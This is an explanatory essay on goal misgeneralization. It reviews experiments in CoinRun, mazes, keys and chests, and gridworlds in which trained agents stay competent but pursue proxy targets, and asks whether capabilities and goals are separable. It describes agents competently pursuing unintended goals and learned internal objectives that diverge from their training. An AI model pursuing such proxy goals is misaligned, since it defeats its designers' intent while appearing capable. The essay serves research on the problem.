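# Goal misgeneralization results as evidence that capabilities and goals come apart

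## The claim and the terms it uses

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system still acts competently in a situation unlike those in its training, but towards an outcome its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a program that chooses the player's moves) on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still dealt with the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

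Many people who write about AI risk take this as evidence that an AI system's capabilities and goals are separable. They argue that the two must be distinct and able to combine in different ways, because the agent's skill survived the change of level and its goal did not. The same agent can also be described more modestly, as having learned a set of habits that suited the training levels. On this description, moving the coin disrupted one habit and left the rest intact. Choosing between these descriptions requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

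### Rewards, policies and proxies

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning. In this method, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple set-up. The agent sees a picture of an 8-by-8 maze containing an object, such as a red cross, and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. Each episode uses a new maze, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. Training runs for 3 million steps.

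Training of this kind produces a policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Here the policy is a neural network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) stresses that once training ends, what the agent does no longer depends on the reward. The reward shaped the network, but in a new maze the agent's next move depends only on the network and the image it receives.

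That matters when there is a distribution shift, meaning any difference between the situations met in training and those met in testing or use. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy case. Suppose all the doors in an agent's training mazes happen to be red, and the designers reward it for reaching a door:

$O_{\text{base}} = 1$ if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

In those mazes another rule would hand out exactly the same rewards:

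$O_{\text{alt}} = 1$ if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent is then put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, it might reliably go to either the door or the red objects. Its training scores would have looked the same either way. Reaching a door is the intended goal, which is what the designers rewarded and wanted. Redness is a proxy, a feature or outcome that goes with reward in training but not always afterwards. In CoinRun, the proxy is the right-hand end of the level.

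*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) makes the same point without mentioning goals. Training searches for network settings that score well on the training data. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on that data but produce different behaviour on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others) and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

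*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this precise with a lemma about a training objective $U$ and a rival objective $\tilde{U}$. Suppose that in every training situation the same policies are optimal for both, and that in some situation outside training every policy optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$. Then a training process that may return any robustly capable agent that does well on $U$ in training may return one that misgeneralizes. The proof is short because it starts with an agent that competently pursues $\tilde{U}$ in all situations, in training and outside it, and checks that this agent would do well on $U$ in training. The lemma therefore establishes that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the agent's competence carries over to all situations, which is what is disputed about CoinRun.

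Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is often easier to learn. It may rest on features that are simpler or that the network picks up more readily, or the agent may achieve it more often along the way. They compare this to humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive success but who mostly care about things like food and love. They also name two preconditions for the failure. The training levels must vary enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise agents tend to memorise action sequences, and there must be a proxy that tracks reward in training but not later. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure.

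### Two failures that are easy to confuse with it

An agent can also do badly after a distribution shift because it stops acting competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls this capability misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around an obstacle-filled landscape. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot skilfully past the obstacles and collected so many penalties that it scored worse than an agent that did nothing would have.

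Goal misgeneralization is also different from reward misspecification. Ngo and colleagues call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what the designer prefers. Their example is a simulated claw that human judges were supposed to reward for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grab, and the judges rewarded it. CoinRun's reward does not have this flaw. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin.

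Langosco and colleagues offer a practical way to tell these cases apart, which is to look at the score. The claw does the wrong thing and scores well on the reward function. The CoinRun agent does the wrong thing and scores badly, by the same reward function that trained it. (A single system can suffer from both problems, with a flawed reward that it then generalizes in an unwanted way.)

However, "correct" here means only that the designers gave the right feedback on every level the agent played. The levels they chose left open whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say that the link from situation to reward was underspecified in CoinRun, so the outcome depended on the network's inductive biases. They found that more varied training levels helped.

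### Where the name came from

People had raised similar worries informally since at least 2016, but Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues and a note by Vlad Mikulik, both from 2019, as perhaps the first to distinguish the two kinds of failure explicitly.

The 2019 paper was specifically about mesa-optimizers, trained networks that search over possible plans or outputs and rank them by an objective represented inside the network. This internal objective could differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two match inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want. If the internal and training objectives agree only on past training data, then in new surroundings the system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

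"Risks from Learned Optimization" also warns against inferring objectives too freely from behaviour. Any system has a "behavioral objective", the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has one, since it can be said to optimize for behaving like a bottle cap. Saying that a system has an internal objective is a stronger claim, because it concerns how the system works.

Later that summer, Mikulik (2019) developed the distinction in *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the same collaboration. Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the amount of performance a system keeps when conditions change. Mikulik proposed splitting it into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". More robustness is then not always better, since one might prefer a system that gets thoroughly confused in new situations to one that stays competent at the wrong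 thing. He acknowledged that the single quantity has an obvious measure, how far the score drops, while his two axes did not. A commenter on the note suggested that for imperfect agents there may be no principled way to divide capabilities from preferences, but thought this probably went too far, since "lack of capability" is the more natural description when a robot plans badly in a new setting because its search algorithm cannot cope.

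Experiments followed in 2021, when Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the first explicit demonstrations of what they called "objective robustness failures" in a workshop paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the fuller 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards and to avoid having two names for one phenomenon.

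The 2019 idea concerned a search process inside the network. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can happen without such a process, and that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address one. The definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require the network to represent a goal internally either. The CoinRun result therefore meets a looser standard than that of the hypothesis that prompted it, and anyone who cites it as proof of internal goals still has to show that the network has them.

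### The separability reading

According to the separability reading, training gave the CoinRun agent an ability to get through levels and a target to use it on. Moving the coin left the ability intact and showed that the target had been wrong all along. If the ability can carry over to new conditions while the target proves wrong, the two are distinct, and the same ability could have served a different target.

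Ngo and colleagues describe a machine for which this would be literally true. It has a learned transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, and a learned reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, which predicts how much reward a state brings. To act, it simulates sequences of actions with the transition model, scores them with the reward model, and picks a good one. If the reward model is biased, improving the transition model can make matters worse, because the machine plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Replacing the reward model would also direct the same planning skill towards a new goal, with nothing to relearn. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar division when they say that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function.

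The CoinRun agent, however, is a single network that maps pixels to moves, with no separately built transition model and reward model for planning. The picture fits only if training produced an equivalent division inside that network, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far such networks plan towards internal goals.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) still read the experiments this way in *Institutional AI*, a proposal for governing groups of AI agents through outside rules and sanctions. Under the heading "Capabilities besides Alignment", they call the experiments the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence" and conclude that "capabilities generalize while goals do not". The passage supports the first of the three problems that motivate their proposal, that capable models can acquire internal goals which diverge from what developers specified.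 This claim goes well beyond the observed behavior of an agent running to the right.

### The heuristics reading

On the rival view, the agent learned a set of heuristics that work only under certain training conditions, rather than a general ability that could serve different goals. It jumps when a gap comes close and keeps moving right. Jumping still worked on the test levels because the gaps and enemies looked the same as before, but moving right no longer led to the coin, which had been moved. If so, "the skill generalized and the goal did not" would only describe which feature of the game the experimenters changed.

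If Langosco and colleagues had changed something the jumping relied on, the agent should have lost that skill too, and there is some sign of this. The slides for their 2022 conference talk illustrate capability failure with the same game, changing only the image contrast. A defender of separability could fairly reply that bad contrast spoils the agent's view of the level but may leave its skill intact, though this assumes that the agent has a skill separate from its responses to particular pictures.

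The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (2023), compares the two pictures for advanced AI in general. In the clean picture, a system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and training can change what is in the slot without changing the engine. In the messy picture, goal-directed behaviour comes from a "tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics", and capabilities are hard to distinguish from goals. He imagines two equally able people applying for work on a factory farm. One loves the job, and the other is an animal-rights advocate who wants to give the wages to charity. The advocate will probably do the work worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects both what he values and how well he can perform.

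Carlsmith calls it a very open question how far real systems will resemble the clean picture. He admits that he is not fully clear on the distinction himself, and he suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle. A bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Yet people can often do a decent job on the first try when given an arbitrary task, and Carlsmith expects AI systems that match humans across many tasks to have some reusable engine of that sort too.

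A direct way to test whether a person's skill is retargetable is to describe a new task to them and watch what they do. In the CoinRun test, the researchers moved the coin and left the trained policy unchanged, so the test did not show whether the agent could have used its skill at crossing levels for another goal.

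## What the agents did in the experiments

Langosco and colleagues ran their other experiments in the same way as the CoinRun test. They trained an agent on one version of a video game, changed the game, and observed what the agent did without further learning. They adapted the games from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. A typical agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It chose each move using only the current screen image, with no memory of earlier ones. The results were consistent across several training runs with different random starting values.

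### The four games

In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so the agent never had to do anything after reaching the wall. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent trained in the same way jumping up and down against the right-hand wall of a test level, with the coin behind it. The coin is still on the screen, so lack of memory can't explain this behavior.

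In the maze game, a mouse must find a piece of cheese, which is normally placed at random. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then placed it at random for the test. Hubinger had suggested a test of this kind. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. This is better evidence of skill than running right in CoinRun, because each maze has different walls and the agent has to find a route to the corner rather than move in a single direction.

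In a variant of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location was not a clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target, but not both. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem), and occasionally got stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, and its training did not specify this.

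Brown and Young later found the opposite preference in their maze agents, for which shape generally mattered more than colour. Some of these agents had a second round of training on a different object. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 objects (four colours and six shapes) made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair. Of all the colours and shapes, the cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest.

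Brown and Young say that earlier work on convolutional networks, the usual kind for processing images, would lead one to expect a preference for shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and theirs favoured colour. The particular colours and shapes may matter more than any general rule about which kind of feature agents prefer. Neither study is decisive, since Langosco and colleagues tried only one pair of objects and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

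Brown and Young also tested whether an agent's choices between objects were consistent. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, like a chess rating, and then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, because it only ever rewarded agents for reaching one object at a time. Brown and Young also found that features of the first goal still attracted agents after the second round of training, even if the second goal didn't share them. An agent's wrong target may therefore be left over from a goal it was correctly rewarded for reaching earlier.

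The last game, keys and chests, is also a maze. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening chests gives a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent learned this goal because it comes across keys more often than rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from.

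The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these displayed keys and left the remaining chests closed. This doesn't fit well with the description of the agent as a competent key collector, which would have no use for keys it already owns. The behaviour is easier to explain as a learned response to pictures of keys, which the heuristics reading would predict.

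### What the CoinRun agent was heading for

There are at least two possible explanations for why the CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level. It may have learned to move right or to go to the tall wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish between these, using tests that rely on the training algorithm producing both an actor and a critic.

The actor is the policy, which selects the next move. The critic takes the same image as input and estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate and makes the actor more likely to repeat moves that turned out better than estimated. After training, the critic does not affect what the agent does. In these experiments, the actor and critic shared the network layers that process the image and had separate layers on top.

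To find out what the critic had learned to value, Langosco and colleagues averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They caution that the coin may still have had some influence on the estimates. The critic had apparently learned that reward comes at the wall, which was true on every level used in training.

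They then changed the end wall so the agent could walk through it. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right (n = 114). An actor that shared the critic's target should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

The actor's proxy for the coin was moving right, and the critic's was the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of everything. The mismatch also makes it hard to say that training gave the network a single goal, since two parts of it learned different targets from the same rewards.

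The result at the wall is good evidence against a wall-seeking policy, but weaker evidence that the agent had a goal in any fuller sense. A policy that aims to get as far right as it can would walk through the wall, but so would a policy that moves right whenever nothing is in the way. Langosco and colleagues don't claim more than this, and say that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes.

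### How much the coin mattered

An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this, so the coin apparently had a small effect on what they did.

Shah and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network that did have memory. They found that their agents scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, and concluded that the agents collected coins only by accident.

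Armstrong and colleagues compared their trained agent with a crude baseline policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the baseline collected it 55.50% of the time. The researchers think the agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from its being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also report that the 2022 paper used a different baseline, which one of its authors confirmed, so these figures can't be compared directly with that paper's.

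The three teams used different agents and baselines, and the coin most likely has a weak effect on some agents and none on others. In all three experiments, the agents headed for the end of the level and seem to have picked up most of their coins by accident.

The crude policy can dodge hazards only by chance, yet it collected almost as many coins on the test levels as an agent with 200 million steps of training. The number of coins collected is therefore a poor measure of how much skill an agent has kept. A better measure is whether the agent gets across the level alive.

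Langosco and colleagues tracked failures of capability separately from goal misgeneralization. They counted a failure of capability when the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin and went to the end. They plot both rates as curves on one graph, without stating percentages. The rate of capability failures comes from training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, but the rate of goal misgeneralization comes from test levels, where the coin can be anywhere.

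The graph therefore doesn't directly show how often agents died on the changed levels. There is little reason to expect a big difference, because moving the coin leaves the enemies and gaps as they were. In every episode counted as goal misgeneralization, the agent got through a changed level, because an episode counts only if the agent reaches the end. But the test put little strain on the agent's skill, because it added nothing new to jump over or avoid.

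### More cases from DeepMind

Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind added cases with a different kind of change between training and testing. The most striking is the agent that followed a bot as it visited coloured spheres in the wrong order. The agent came from another DeepMind project, which aimed to get agents to learn by watching others, not to produce this failure.

In that project's training, the partner bot disappeared at random moments, so the agent had to remember the right order and continue alone. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, but it was also trained on a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner's position easy to rely on.

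For the test, Shah and colleagues kept the wrong-order bot, which they call an "anti-expert", in place throughout. The agent's inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had access to the penalties for following the bot. An agent that was trying to collect reward could have responded to the penalties by leaving the bot and looking for the right order itself. But following had been reliable throughout training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop.

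This case also shows that a skill and a goal can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues list imitating a demonstration as the agent's misgeneralized goal and imitating another agent as one of its capabilities. The anti-expert test shows that the agent could still get past obstacles while following the wrong bot, but its learned tendency to imitate was both a skill and the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues built another case, Monster Gridworld, to see what happens when an agent runs for longer than it did in training. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1 and being caught by a monster gives −1. A shield gives no reward, but if a monster runs into an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best approach is to collect shields while monsters remain and switch to apples when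 they are gone.

They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. There are almost always monsters left during the first 25 steps, so the agents with the shortest training had hardly ever seen a grid without them. In the longer test these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields they no longer needed. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. (Each group had ten training runs, of which Shah and colleagues dropped the best and the worst.)

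The agents created the new situation themselves by being good at destroying monsters. Nobody changed the rules or moved anything. Shah and colleagues describe a range of possible goals, from wanting shields only when monsters are present to always preferring shields to apples, and the 25-step agents fell somewhere in the middle. They valued shields too much in a situation that their training had barely covered, which is hard to describe as swapping one goal for another.

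In Tree Gridworld, another of their cases, the agent never stops learning. It gets a reward for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left standing. At first the agent chops so badly that getting better at chopping always increases its reward. As it improves, it cuts down nearly all the trees, then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave trees alone when there are few. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

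Shah and colleagues interpret this behaviour as that of an agent whose goal was to chop trees as fast as possible. One could equally say that the agent hadn't yet learned to manage a forest, which would make the failure a gap in its skills. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, and the interpretation depends more on the reader's preference here than in the other cases.

### Changing the training levels

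If agents learn a proxy because no training level separates it from the intended goal, adding levels that do should make them less likely to learn it. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of CoinRun's training levels. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares made this more likely still.

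Shah and colleagues found that even less variety in the coin's position could be enough. They trained agents only on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth, and these agents collected coins anywhere in the test levels.

The misgeneralization was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues call somewhat surprising. With a larger region, going to the exact corner no longer reliably finds the cheese even in training, so the agents kept following the proxy even though they were already losing some reward by doing so.

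Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured more carefully how rare the helpful levels can be. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly in it and still do badly at the intended goal. A maze is usually distinguishing unless the cheese is in the corner.

The researchers built three small grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, which is the proxy. They fed the dish's position into the network six times and the cheese's position once, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing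 levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing.

With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong target in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and an agent can keep pursuing its proxy after seeing a fair number of levels that contradict it.

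A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so on average

$$\text{loss in training} \leq \alpha.$$

Real training stops when the policy is good enough, say within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, the proxy policy is good enough and training may settle on it. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of the levels in use are distinguishing, and that pursuing the proxy can cost more than $C$ on each of them. Then there is a policy that passes in training and has

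$$\text{loss in use} > \beta C.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, an agent could lose at most 0.01 points per level in training but more than 0.5 points per level afterwards. Like the lemma about rival objectives, this example shows only that the failure is possible, so experiments were needed to test whether it happens.

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to have the agent practise most on the levels where it has the most to gain. They measure this by regret, the gap between the best score any policy could get on a level and the score the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, with $V$ standing for the expected score under the intended goal,

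$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot of regret when it isn't. A training method that selects mazes with high regret will therefore keep using those with the cheese elsewhere, even if they are rare at first. The ideal version, minimax regret, finds the policy with the smallest regret on its worst mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels, provided the policy can see everything relevant about the level it is in.

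Real training methods only approximate this. One method the researchers tried stores high-regret levels and replays them. Another also makes small edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, agents trained with every regret-based method learned to go for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. The editing method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, as long as the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level.

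A developer wouldn't normally know the best possible score, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried estimating it from the highest score the agent had reached on the level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, and an agent rarely gets a high score on them by luck. Its highest score on such a level is therefore low, so the method underestimates regret and doesn't bring the level back often enough.

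The methods also need some distinguishing levels to find. When the training mix had none, the editing method could still succeed if its edits were allowed to create them, for instance by moving the cheese. This requires someone to have built a game in which the cheese can move and the reward is still correct when it does.

These experiments also give better evidence than CoinRun did that the failing agents were still competent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well the agents did on ordinary levels and how well they achieved the proxy on distinguishing levels. Agents that did badly at getting the cheese were good at reaching the corner or the dish. In keys and chests, the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying, since no more than three could be of use. This measures skill on the changed levels, but only for the target the agent was already pursuing, so we can't tell from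 it how well the same agent could have reached the cheese.

The researchers also mapped where one agent from each training condition succeeded in the corner game. Each agent played 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different position. Agents trained with better methods or on more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed in parts of the maze. These patchy results look more like an agent learning to respond to cheese in one part of the maze after another. If training had simply replaced the goal of reaching the corner with the goal of reaching the cheese, the agent would be expected to go for the cheese wherever it was. But an agent might also fail in some parts of the maze because it is bad at navigating to them.

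Armstrong and colleagues had earlier tried to fix the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards on the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, starts with an agent trained on ordinary levels. The agent explores 50 levels with the coin in random places and saves the pictures it sees in the first 50 steps. An algorithm then compares these with pictures from the original training and produces two guesses about what the reward was for. One guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin.

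A "prudent" version of the agent aimed for the average of the two guesses and collected the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. In another version, a person chose which of two pictures showed the right goal. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, with the chosen guess as its reward, and collected the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it produced the two guesses.

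Armstrong and colleagues' result comes closer than the other CoinRun experiments to giving a trained agent a new target. Their agent practiced for only 100,000 steps, compared with the 200 million used to train the standard agent, which suggests that it reused much of what it already knew about getting through levels. But they don't report how an untrained network would do after the same practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the final score came from the old skills.

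## How capability and goal are defined

In most of these experiments, researchers watched an agent and judged whether it was still competent and what goal it was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues offer definitions that would make these judgements more exact. The first is based on comparing two ways of predicting an agent's moves, and the second on what someone could quickly train the agent to do. Neither requires the agent to have separate parts for its skills and its goal.

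### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues use a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to decide what reward an agent appears to optimize.

The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking the physical stance instead means predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises Dennett's view for AI safety researchers. On this view, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour for a given observer.

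Orseau and colleagues compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions of several systems. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is the better tool. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a policy network that plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that only reacts to its current input.

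To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues use two families of descriptions. A device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent is a reward function, plus the assumption that the system acts more or less optimally by that reward. Langosco and colleagues write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what happened in an episode, and define

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

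Each sum is a mixture, or weighted average, of many predictions. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function $R$ or device $d$ seemed before anyone saw the trajectory. Each remaining term is the probability that a system pursuing $R$, or following the rule $d$, would produce that trajectory.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Bayes' rule then gives a new weight to each possible goal:

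$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent trying to get the coin would make the same moves as one trying to reach the end. Only levels with the coin somewhere else can change the relative weights of these two goals.

### What the gridworld test measures

Langosco and colleagues tried out this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. They didn't train a network for this test. Instead, they wrote scripts that imitate four kinds of behaviour:

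- In the "in-distribution" case, the script takes the shortest path from a random start to a fixed square, which is the intended goal.
- For goal misgeneralization, it takes the shortest path to the same fixed square, but the intended goal is now elsewhere.
- For capability failure, it moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the route from the original start to the goal, it follows that route.
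- In the robust case, it takes the shortest path to the intended goal, wherever that is.

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
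| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the gap between 14.1 and 30 is 15.9. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the agent mixture gave the observed moves about 8 million ($e^{15.9}$) times the probability that the device mixture did.

The result for capability failure is much closer, at 72 for the agent mixture against 69 for the device mixture, and neither predicted the moves well. Guessing each of 50 moves at random from the four directions would also score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$. The script therefore counts as a device because the agent mixture did slightly worse than guessing, not because anyone found a simple rule behind its moves. The method allows only two kinds of description, so it selects one even when both are poor.

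The comparison measures how well each family of descriptions predicts a path, but it doesn't show how the system produced that path. Suppose we replaced the script for goal misgeneralization with a table that lists one move for every square, and the moves always led to the same corner. The table would contain no reward function and do no planning. But it would produce the same paths as a script that heads for that corner, so it would score as an agent by the same margin.

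The table scores as an agent partly because the devices in this test are limited. A device receives only the type of square directly ahead in the direction of its last move, while an agent receives its position on the grid, so no device can follow the rule "from this square, go left". Orseau and colleagues consider letting devices be any computer program, with shorter programs getting more weight. A device could then include a general planner and a reward function, and would fit the behaviour as well as the agent description does, with a fixed penalty for the planner's length. To limit this effect, they suggest also giving less weight to slow programs. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on such choices, which is why Orseau and colleagues present their definition of agency as relative.

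The agent family also has a kind of separability built into it, because all its members choose actions in the same near-optimal way and differ only in their reward function. A policy that fits this family well behaves as if its goal could be replaced without changing its capabilities, but it may not have a separate goal component internally.

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for the grid. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so they classified the CoinRun agent informally. It isn't obvious which description the calculation would favour for that agent. In one of the examples from Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid and turns whenever it faces a wall. It scores better as a device (20.09) than as an agent (45.55), where lower is better,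 even though one could say that it wants to avoid walls. "Keep moving right and jump at obstacles" looks like a similar rule. But a full list of when to jump might be so long that the agent description would score better, as it does for AlphaGo's network. The mouse that goes to the corner is a safer case of goal-like behaviour, because its best move depends on the layout of the whole maze.

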